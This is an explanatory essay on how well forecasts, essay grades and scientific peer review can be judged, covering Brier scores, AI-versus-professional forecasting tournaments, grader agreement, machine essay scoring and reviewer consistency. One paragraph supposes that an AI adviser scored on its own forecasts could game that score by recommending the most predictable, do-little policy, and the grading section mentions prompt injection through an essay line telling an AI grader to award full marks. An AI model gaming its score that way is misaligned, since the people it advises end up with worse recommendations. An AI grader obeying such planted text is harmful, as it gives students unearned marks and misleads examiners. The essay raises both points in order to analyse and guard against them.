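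The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the count comes in at 380, the 70 percent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it comes in at 420, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who says 50 percent gets 0.25 either way. (Brier's original version also adds the squared error for the opposite outcome, which doubles these numbers.)

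Forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by exaggerating. An adviser who believes the chance is 70 percent, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90 percent to sound more decisive, she can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse, although the official reading her report might well prefer the more confident forecast.

A score on one question means little, since a 70 percent forecast should miss three times in ten. An average over many questions still depends on how hard they were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so a fair test compares forecasters with one another. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores from October 2025 of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A forecaster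 who always gave the actual outcome a 72 percent chance would score about 0.08, and one who always gave it 68 percent would score about 0.10.

### AI models against professional forecasters

That gap has since nearly closed. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular series, FutureEval, in which AI systems ("bots") and professional forecasters answer the same questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines each team's answers, mostly by taking the median, and compares the two teams question by question.

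In the summer 2026 round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The bots had trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

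These points come from a logarithmic scoring rule, not the Brier score. For example, on a yes-or-no question, one side leads by 20 points if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 61 percent and the other side gave it 50 percent. The lead is 0.26 points if the probabilities were 50.1 and 50 percent.

After the spring round, Metaculus warned that a statistically insignificant gap does not prove the two sides are equal. That comparison covered 99 questions, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. The best individual professionals may still have an edge. In the summer round, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Pooling more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

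ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, gives similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This is weaker evidence than the Metaculus results, because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, where a forecaster can copy the current price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

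Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, he thought they were close, as he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

An official could reasonably give an AI model's forecasts about as much weight as a professional's on questions like those in the tournaments. Typical questions in the spring round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date, and their answers were known within months. But a homelessness policy may take five years to show its effects, and Tetlock found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about that far ahead.

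### What a forecast score leaves out

An adviser whose forecasts score well can still give bad advice. Suppose an adviser says that the count has a 70 percent chance of falling below 400 if the city spends the money on rent subsidies, and a 40 percent chance if it spends the money on shelters. The council chooses subsidies, the count falls to 380, and the forecast earns a good score of 0.09. The 40 percent forecast can't be scored because the city did not build the shelters. If the true chance with shelters was 90 percent, the adviser earned a good score despite recommending the worse policy for meeting that target.

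Comparing cities that chose subsidies with cities that chose shelters only partly fills this gap, because richer cities may be more likely to choose subsidies and may have falling homelessness anyway. Assigning subsidies by lottery removes that problem, but comparing people who do and don't receive them still doesn't measure citywide effects, such as higher rents, because they affect both groups.

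Forecast scores also leave out values. Two advisers may agree that £2 million would give 200 people a permanent home or 600 people a shelter bed. Their forecasts would get identical scores, but one could recommend the homes and the other the beds. More accurate forecasts would make the trade-off clearer, but the council would still have to decide how much a home is worth compared with a bed, and whether to put the people in most danger first.

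Training an AI adviser on the accuracy of its own forecasts could make its advice worse. A forecaster who honestly reports a probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), and lower scores are better. The expected score is about 0.05 for a cautious policy with a 95 percent chance of meeting its target, and 0.25 for an ambitious one with an even chance. A model that chose both the policy and the forecast could improve its score by recommending whatever was most predictable, which will often mean changing very little. Developers can avoid this by scoring the model only on questions and policies chosen by other people. Someone then has to decide which consequences to ask about, and the city's residents may disagree about that as much as they did about the policy.

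## Grading student essays

A student essay usually has no later effect that could show what grade it deserved, but examiners can have several people grade it and see how closely they agree. Testing organisations have published such comparisons since at least 1950, and have since put much of their work into getting graders to agree.

### Fifty-three readers without a shared standard

In the best-known comparison, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers, who worked for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, wanted to know how educated people grade when given no standard.

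Readers chose from nine grades. Of the 300 papers, 94 percent received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers' grades was 0.31. If grades follow a bell curve, a paper in one reader's top half has about a 60 percent chance of being in another reader's top half, compared with 50 percent if their grades were unrelated.

The spread of grades somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because a few eccentric readers among the 53 can produce the extreme grades. The correlation does not have this problem. Similarity among the papers does not explain the low correlation either, since the students varied widely in ability.

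Readers might disagree because they are careless or because they want different things from an essay. To tell these apart, the researchers used factor analysis, which looks for patterns in the correlations between every pair of readers (1,378 pairs here). Roughly, this means finding what all the readers have in common, then checking whether groups of them still resemble one another once that is set aside. Careless mistakes would not produce such groups, because one reader's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

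Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement among readers about general merit, plus five "schools of thought". *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the five factors as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. A reader who cares most about ideas might give an 8 to a paper with an original argument and a dozen spelling mistakes, while one who cares most about mechanics might give it a 4, and both could give the same grades if they reread it a week later.

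Different standards explained only part of the variability in grades. More than half of it was either random or peculiar to a single reader. The exact number of schools is also somewhat uncertain. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analysed 20 readers' grades on 38 essays. They also found considerable general agreement, but their three groups were weak enough to be due to chance.

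### How examiners raised agreement

An exam board can't defend a grade that depends this much on who reads the essay. Over the following decades, boards developed fairly standard remedies.

Graders begin with a scoring guide, which describes what an essay must do to earn each score. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed guide from Estonia's national exams. Graders of the trial digital exams give 0 to 3 points in each of nine categories. In some categories they count mistakes, but count each type only once, so they have to decide which mistakes are of the same type. Other criteria are vague, such as whether the title is "captivating".

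Readers can interpret the same words differently, so boards add anchor essays. These are real student papers that experienced readers have discussed and agreed to use as examples of each score. A reader unsure whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4 can compare it with the anchor essays for those scores.

Readers then train on practice essays. They score each essay without knowing the agreed score, then compare the two scores and discuss any differences with a group leader. Many boards let readers grade real essays only after they match the agreed scores often enough. During grading, supervisors may also mix in essays with agreed scores, and retrain or remove readers who have become too harsh or too lenient.

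Finally, two people can grade each essay independently, with another person brought in if their scores differ too much. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, the grade is the average of two experts' scores unless they differ by more than 30 percent, in which case a third expert reads the essay. A third expert was needed for 5.5 percent of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5 percent of 7,672 in 2024. This procedure makes the final grade depend less on any one reader, but it does not bring the readers' own scores closer together.

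Readers agree much more after these steps than they did in 1961. In a 2012 contest for scoring software, pairs of trained readers reached quadratic weighted kappas (the measure that gives partial credit for near misses) of about 0.6 to 0.85 on eight sets of American school essays. Agreement in university marking, which usually involves less training, falls in between. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which pairs of examiners, marking blind, gave marks that correlated at 0.47 to 0.72.

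The difference is not due to training alone. Exam boards mostly recruit teachers, whereas the 1961 readers came from six fields, and the essays and scales differed too. Some boards also report how often two readers score within one point of each other, which can be high by chance. Suppose 80 percent of essays get a 3 or a 4, in equal numbers, and the rest are split equally between 2 and 5. Two readers who assigned scores at random in those proportions would be within a point of each other 82 percent of the time.

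Many grades remain open to argument even with a guide and two readers. Estonian students lodged 69 appeals in 2023, of which 51 percent led to a higher score, and 96 in 2024, of which 60 percent did. Appealed essays are a tiny, self-selected share of the total, so these figures are weak evidence about the typical grade, but they suggest that a fresh reading of a disputed essay often produces a different result.

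### Whether agreement narrowed good writing

Critics of these methods accept that readers now agree more, but object to how examiners achieved that agreement. If readers from five schools of thought value different things in an essay, examiners can use a guide to make them agree by having most of them ignore what they value. The writing scholar Bob Broad charged that the 1961 study "set out to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. Haswell, who once made a similar criticism, says the study is known in his field as an "evil grandfather" to later rubrics.

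Readers may also agree about the wrong things. Thompson, in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, observes that English teachers can agree consistently when they quickly sort papers by general impression, but that nobody knows which qualities decide the sorting. Gardiner (2004), in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions and Final Assessments*, reports a related objection, that readers in large exams work hastily and let their first impressions determine the score.

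Testing researchers usually reply that a score can't measure anything well if it changes with the reader. Under standard test theory, if the peculiarities of one reader's grading are unrelated to some outcome, such as a student's later writing, the correlation between that reader's grades and the outcome can't exceed the square root of the correlation between readers. When the correlation between readers is 0.31, the limit is about 0.56, and when it is 0.75, the limit is about 0.87.

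Unreliable grading also threatened the essay's place in exams. Huddleston (1952), in *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, could not show that essay questions measured anything beyond verbal ability, which objective questions also measured. An exam board that believed essays measured nothing more had good reason to drop them and save the cost of reading them. Even if essay grades measure only verbal ability, essay questions may encourage more writing in schools than multiple-choice tests do.

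Haswell also defends the study's lead author, Paul Diederich. Diederich later devised a scale with eight weighted criteria, which Haswell says he intended as a "common vocabulary" for teachers who disagreed about a paper, not as a way to give it a single score. Diederich had earlier called for folders of each student's work and wrote that the whole system of marks was bad. This clears him of the motive critics attribute to him, but it doesn't answer their complaint about what rubrics became.

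Agreement alone proves little, as the critics argue, but the testers are right that grades as inconsistent as those of 1961 could not have been very valid. Settling the dispute would require testing whether trained or untrained readers' grades better predict something both sides care about.

Training readers to agree on every criterion can't show how much each one should count, so someone has to decide. Estonia's current upper secondary exam rates four components on levels from 1 to 5 and multiplies each level by a fixed number: 5 for content, 4 for spelling and grammar, 2 for style and 1 for structure. Suppose two essays both reach level 4 in style and structure. One has excellent content (level 5) and poor spelling (level 2), and the other has average content (level 3) and excellent spelling (level 5). The essay with better spelling wins 47 to 45. If the multipliers for content and spelling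 were 6 and 3 instead, the essay with better content would win 48 to 45.

### Predicting grades from word counts

Machine scoring is a harder test of these grades, because a program that predicts them well on ordinary essays may predict them very poorly once writers know what raises its scores.

The education researcher Ellis Page built the first such system, Project Essay Grade, in the 1960s. Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that Page distinguished the qualities he cared about, such as apt choice of words, from measurable stand-ins for them, such as the proportion of uncommon words. His program measured features like essay length, sentence length and punctuation in essays that people had already graded. It then used regression, a statistical method, to find the weights for these features that best reproduced the grades, and applied those weights to new essays.

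An invented formula for predicting scores on a scale of 1 to 6 shows the weakness. It starts at 0.5, then adds 0.004 for each word and 0.5 for each letter in the average word. An essay of 500 words that average 4.6 letters scores 0.5 + 2 + 2.3 = 4.8. Adding 200 words of the same average length raises the score to 5.6, even if they contribute nothing.

ETS's later program, e-rater, worked on the same principle with more features. It estimated how sophisticated the vocabulary was from the rarity and length of words, and scored organisation and development largely from the number of sections and their average length. This can work well on ordinary essays, because students who write well in a timed exam also tend to write more and know more words. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* mentions a 2012 University of Akron study that found little difference between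 machine and human grades across large batches of essays.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a writing scholar at MIT, and three undergraduates set out to separate the surface features of writing from its meaning. In four weekly meetings, they built the BABEL generator, which turns one to three keywords into a meaningless but grammatical-looking essay full of long words. One essay includes the claim that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction".

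Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to an ETS practice site for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school admission test. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Of those 16, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit. He had lengthened some essays by interleaving paragraphs from two. Other early programs reportedly gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

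In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor trained a detector that told BABEL essays from genuine ones without error. When they ran it on 434,656 real exam responses, it flagged 76, all of which human experts had already given the lowest score or judged unscorable. In important exams, a person usually reviews flagged essays, so the detector is a safeguard against BABEL.

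The detector is a much weaker safeguard against students, who would never hand in such nonsense. Perelman worried that coaching schools would teach students to pad essays and memorise rare words, which the detector would miss. The evidence on how well such coaching works is mixed. In an earlier ETS experiment, replacing up to 5 percent of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms left e-rater's score unchanged in 80 to 90 percent of cases. But on average, e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human readers did. ETS researchers suggested that students there may have memorised long passages, which human readers would mark down as slightly off the topic.

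The program's scoring errors varied between groups of writers. It scored African American students lower than human readers did. Perelman attributes part of this variation to which mistakes e-rater could detect. It was good at spotting non-standard verb forms but missed about half of the mistakes with articles such as "a" and "the", which native speakers of Mandarin often find difficult.

### Language models as graders

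Unlike those programs, a large language model can grade an essay without first learning from thousands of graded ones. A teacher can give it the question, the criteria and the essay. Results vary widely. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that agreement with human raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97 and was mostly above 0.30. Most of those studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

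Corsi and colleagues tested three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. They compared the models' marks, out of 100, with the official ones. The best agreement (kappa), from a single model or a combination of all three, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no model was best at all three universities.

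The models' marks bunched in the middle. When the human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3 points. On average, the models marked work about 12 points too high if its human mark was below 50, and about 12 points too low if it was first-class (70 or above). Neither telling the models to avoid this nor giving them the university's full rubric made any of them more accurate, and the rubric made Gemini's marks worse. Human readers also get anchor essays and practice, though, which these models did not get.

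Stretching the marks back out afterwards improved Claude's kappa but made the average error slightly larger than before any correction, because it magnified the mistakes in individual marks along with the real differences between essays.

Corsi and colleagues also found that all three models erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors were independent. They conclude that a second model is a poor check on the first. This is probably right, but the 63 percent figure exaggerates the problem because each assignment had only one official mark. If a human marker was too generous, three accurate models would all appear too harsh. Noise in the human marks also spreads them out, so even a perfect marker's scores would look somewhat bunched by comparison. This noise is unlikely to explain the most extreme case, in which Gemini's marks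 at Cambridge varied less than half as much as the human marks.

Results from Estonia are more encouraging for younger students' essays. Karjus and colleagues had several models from 2024 and 2025 grade trial exam essays on a 27-point scale. On ninth-grade essays, GPT-4o's total differed from the mean of two human graders' totals by an average of 2.7 points. In 67 percent of cases, its total fell between the sum of the lowest human scores in each category and the sum of the highest. On twelfth-grade essays, however, GPT-4.1 graded 4.7 points too high, and a stricter prompt reduced this only to 4.3.

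Language models still respond to surface features. In the British study, measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, length and style, together with the university, accounted for 38.5 percent of the variation in the models' combined marks and 11.1 percent of the variation in human marks. Averaging three models removes some of their individual quirks, which explains part of the gap, but the figure for each model alone was still at least 32 percent. Longer, denser assignments got higher marks from both people and models, while assignments with more complex sentences got higher marks only from the models.

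This could disadvantage some groups of students, because vocabulary and style vary with language background and schooling. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models' scores vary with a writer's gender, race and first language, especially when the model can correctly infer them from the text. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), models were stricter than human graders about mechanics. The paper suggests that models may judge writing by the standard of an idealised native speaker by default, but it did not test this.

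BABEL's tricks seem to work much less well than they once did. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system based on a language model, using answers to scenario-based questions rather than school essays. Meaningless padding did not raise scores, duplicated text generally lowered them, and off-topic answers often got the lowest possible score.

Newer tricks exploit the model's ability to follow instructions. A student could, for example, include a line in the essay telling the grader to award full marks. Karjus and colleagues included this risk, known as prompt injection, in their evaluation. An exam board can search for such text, much as ETS searched for BABEL essays, and a human reader would notice it if it were visible.

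It is harder to stop students from submitting essays written by AI. Corsi and colleagues cite survey evidence that 88 percent of British undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work, though not necessarily to write the essay. An essay written by AI may deserve a high mark, but the teacher learns nothing about the student from it. Corsi and colleagues also warn that as writing tools improve, more essays will be polished, and a grader that rewards style will be worst at telling those essays apart.

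## Scientific peer review by human committees

In peer review, researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference publishes it, or a grant application before a funder pays for the work. Reviewers usually know the subject well, but they rarely get the anchor examples and practice rounds that exam boards give to essay graders. Most learn to review by trial and error, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*.

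Some of the clearest measurements of how well reviewers agree come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. Computer science conferences review full papers and are often where those papers are finally published, so their decisions affect careers. At least three reviewers score each paper from 1 to 10, the authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then recommends a decision.

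### Reviewing the same papers twice

In 2014 the conference's chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each one to two committees that worked independently. They analyse the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The 2021 committees did not know about the experiment, whereas in 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates.

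| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

Two committees that each accepted papers at random, at the 2021 rate of 22.7 percent, would have disagreed on 35.1 percent of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often, a kappa of 0.34. The result for 2014 is similar.

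The last row of the table caused the most concern, because it means a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 sample was small, so the true figure could have been between about 36 and 62 percent, but the larger experiment produced almost the same estimate.

NeurIPS also selects a few accepted papers as "orals" and "spotlights", while the rest get only a poster. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for these categories and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. When one committee picked a paper, the other left it off its list 88.8 percent of the time, compared with about 97 percent expected by chance. Some of the papers left off still got a poster, but the other committee rejected 26 of the 54 picks (48 percent) altogether, only slightly below the 51 percent rejection rate for papers that one committee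 had accepted as posters.

Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48 percent of responses, the respondent thought the paper could have gone either way, in 45 percent they stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The experiment may also have created some disagreement, because some authors wrote careful replies only to the committee that had given them better scores.

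Authors do not agree much better about their own work. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked authors at the 2021 conference to rank their submissions by scientific contribution. When two co-authors ranked the same pair of joint papers without ties, they disagreed 32 percent of the time. When a committee accepted only one of an author's two papers, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34 percent of the time.

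Rastogi and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that papers have a "true quality", since authors know their own work as well as anyone. We would also expect this figure if a true ranking existed and authors were fairly good at judging it. If two co-authors each independently had an 80 percent chance of ranking the pair correctly, exactly one of them would be wrong, and they would therefore disagree, 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

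### How much of a score is one reviewer's opinion

Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to estimate how much of a score depends on the paper and how much on the reviewer. It splits each score into three parts:

score = common quality + reviewer offset + individual opinion

Common quality is how much better or worse a paper is than average, and it shifts every reviewer's score equally. The offset is how harsh or generous a reviewer is with every paper. Individual opinion is how much more or less a reviewer likes this particular paper than other reviewers do. Suppose the average score is 5.5 and a paper is one point better than average. A reviewer who is generous by half a point but likes this paper 1.5 points less than others do will give it 5.5 + 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 5.5.

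Cortes and Lawrence fitted the model to about 6,000 scores from 2014. The variance (a measure of spread) was 1.28 for common quality, 0.24 for offsets between harsh and generous reviewers, and 1.27 for individual opinion. After correcting for the offsets, about half of the variation in scores was therefore opinion that other reviewers did not share.

Common quality, which Cortes and Lawrence call "objective", can differ from real quality. To use their example, if every reviewer favoured papers with long reference lists, the model's measure of common quality would include that preference.

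The model predicts how closely two committees will agree. With offsets removed, the scores of two single reviewers should have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises the correlation because their individual opinions partly cancel out. The average of three reviewers keeps the full common variance of 1.28, but the variance from opinion falls to 1.27 / 3, or 0.42. Two such averages should have a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42), or 0.75.

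The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for any number of reviewers. If r is the correlation between single reviewers and k is the number of reviewers in each average, then

correlation between averages = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.50 and k = 3, this is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

The correlation between the two committees' average scores in 2014 was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence call this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for single reviewers. The prediction for average scores is 0.75. The observed correlation is about three standard errors below that (the standard error is 0.065), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The 2021 committees, with many more papers, had a similar correlation of 0.59.

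Differences in how harshly reviewers score cannot explain the gap. Even if the correction had removed none of them, the expected correlation would still be 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.51 / 3), or 0.72.

A likelier explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influence one another. They read each other's reviews and the same reply from the authors, and may then move their scores closer together. If the model was fitted to scores that included these changes, its estimate of common quality would include some of this agreement. This would explain the whole gap if about a quarter of the common variance (0.34 of 1.28) were agreement within one committee that the other did not share.

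In an experiment with grant reviewers, discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has much the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion, and afterwards it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between committees barely changed after the initial reviews, rising from 0.575 to 0.586.

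The model may also be too simple in other ways. For example, it assumes that reviewers' opinions vary equally on every paper, but some papers are probably more divisive than others. Late reviews may also have reduced agreement between the committees. In 2014 they were shorter, less confident and slightly more generous, and the correlation between committees fell as they arrived, though the sample was too small to show that late reviews caused the fall.

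### Agreement among journal and grant reviewers

According to the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of 0.55 between averages of three reviewers implies a correlation of about 0.29 between single reviewers. Researchers have found similar correlations elsewhere.

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so differences between manuscripts accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. Average kappa was 0.17. If reviewers each recommended half of all manuscripts, two reviewers would agree on 58.5 percent of manuscripts, compared with 50 percent by chance. Larger studies found less agreement, which suggests that small studies were more likely to be published if they found high agreement, so the true averages may be even lower. Agreement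 did not differ detectably between disciplines or when journals hid the authors' names.

Grant reviewers are no more consistent. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders averaged 3.5 to 4.7 reviews per application, but would have needed 8 to 14 to reach a correlation of 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

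Training harsh reviewers to be more lenient would do little to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that removing every reviewer's general harshness or leniency would reduce it by only about 1.5 percent. Using specialists would not necessarily help either. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in an application's subject disagreed about 15 percent more than average, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about or received harder applications.

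The most pessimistic result comes from Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They copied the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree at all on the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. Part of the problem was that reviewers could give different scores for the same number of weaknesses, even though each reviewer was consistent, as the researchers explain in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*.

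However, this experiment was an unusually hard test because the NIH had funded all the applications, some immediately and others after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* notes. When applications are this close in quality, even small errors by reviewers can change their ranking. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) shows that reliability estimates often fall to zero in such samples. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites reanalyses that used the full range of applications and found reliabilities of around 0.6 for several reviewers combined.

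Some funders report much higher agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among experts who assessed proposals for a European Union research programme. It suggests that this may be partly because the proposals were generally of high quality. If so, some of the agreement could be due to chance, as with the two lenient editors who accepted almost everything.

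### Whether high scores predict influential work

Reviewers who agree only moderately could still choose work that turns out to matter. To test this, Cortes and Lawrence checked how many citations the 2014 submissions had received after seven years. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few heavily cited papers would not dominate the result.

For the 414 accepted papers, Cortes and Lawrence found a correlation of 0.051 between average quality score and citations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of them published elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

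Some of this difference is expected because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. If scores follow a bell curve and predict citations equally well at every level, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed 0.051 is about two standard errors below 0.15. The evidence therefore supports their conclusion, but less strongly than the contrast between 0.22 and 0.051 suggests.

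Higher agreement about rejections does not show that committees recognise bad papers better than good ones, because most papers fail and committees would agree more often about rejections either way. In 2014 a paper that one committee rejected had an 82 percent chance of rejection by the other, while an accepted paper had only a 50 percent chance of acceptance. If committees chose a quarter of papers at random, these figures would be 75 and 25 percent. The same caution applies to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, in which pairs of grant reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82 percent of poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top ones.

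Citations are also an imperfect measure of what reviewers were asked to judge. NeurIPS reviewers scored each paper separately for likely impact, and among accepted papers that score correlated with citations at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts more citations. A rigorous paper on an unpopular subject could deserve a high score for quality and still have few citations.

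In an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants described in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15 percent fewer citations. A reanalysis, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, found that this relationship was limited to the top 2 percent of scores. Between the top 2 and 20 percent, where the NIH usually has to draw its funding line, scores predicted almost nothing. The relationship at the top may exist because reviewers can recognise exceptional proposals, or because well-known scientists' reputations bring them both better scores and more citations. These data cannot show how well reviewers identify bad proposals, because unfunded projects have no results to compare.

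*Arbitrariness of peer review* (François, 2015) models NeurIPS as a conference whose reviewers can reject bad papers but can't rank the rest, so it checks every paper for basic quality and chooses among the survivors at random. If 86 of the 166 papers in the 2014 experiment passed the check and each committee then tossed a coin for each of them, we would expect about 21 or 22 papers in each of three groups: accepted by both committees, accepted only by the first, and accepted only by the second. The actual numbers were 22, 21 and 22.

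The close fit is weak evidence for the model, which has two adjustable numbers and essentially only two to match. The 2021 data offer a better test. If reviewers agreed on which papers were sound, accepting more of the sound ones should quickly reduce disagreement. At an acceptance rate of 34.4 percent, the model predicts that one committee would reject only about 25 percent of the papers the other accepted. When Beygelzimer and colleagues raised the rate to that level by counting near misses as acceptances, the committee rejected 42.7 percent. Reviewers apparently disagree about which papers meet the basic standard as well as about which are best.

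### Finding errors and judging importance

Part of a reviewer's job, finding errors, is close to a crisp task. A proof may contain a false step, or a medical trial's data may not support its conclusion. Once a reviewer points out such an error, other experts can usually confirm it quickly, even if they would not have found it themselves. Reviewers cannot confirm a result's importance in the same way, since they may agree on every fact in a paper and still disagree about whether the result was worth knowing.

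Researchers have tested how well reviewers find errors by planting mistakes in manuscripts, much as Leike proposed for AI judges. In one experiment, the *BMJ*, a medical journal, gave 607 reviewers three reports of randomised trials with nine major errors added to each. Reviewers found an average of 2.6, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages of 2.58 to 3.0, depending on the report. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an earlier study of a fictitious manuscript, in which 68 percent of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. According to *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing*, no reviewer in such studies found every error, and some found none.

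Reviewers miss natural errors as well as planted ones, though one kind may be easier to notice than the other. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials.

Reviewers may miss errors that would be easy to check if they had the right materials. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out that they seldom have the data or code behind an analysis, and would rarely have time to go through them anyway. A reviewer with only the manuscript could miss a mistyped number in a results table that anyone with the data could easily check.

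An editor averages reviewers' opinions about importance but can combine their lists of errors, because an error counts even if only one reviewer finds it. If each reviewer had a 29 percent chance of finding each of the nine planted errors, three reviewers working independently would together find about 5.8. They would find fewer if they all noticed the same obvious errors.

Missed errors probably also explain some of the disagreement in scores. If one reviewer notices that a proof fails and another does not, they will give different scores even if they value the same things. Showing the second reviewer the error should settle the disagreement. At NeurIPS in 2021, the organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the other had found what they considered a fatal flaw. Whether a flaw is fatal can itself be a fuzzy judgement, and in two more cases the committees disagreed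 about it.

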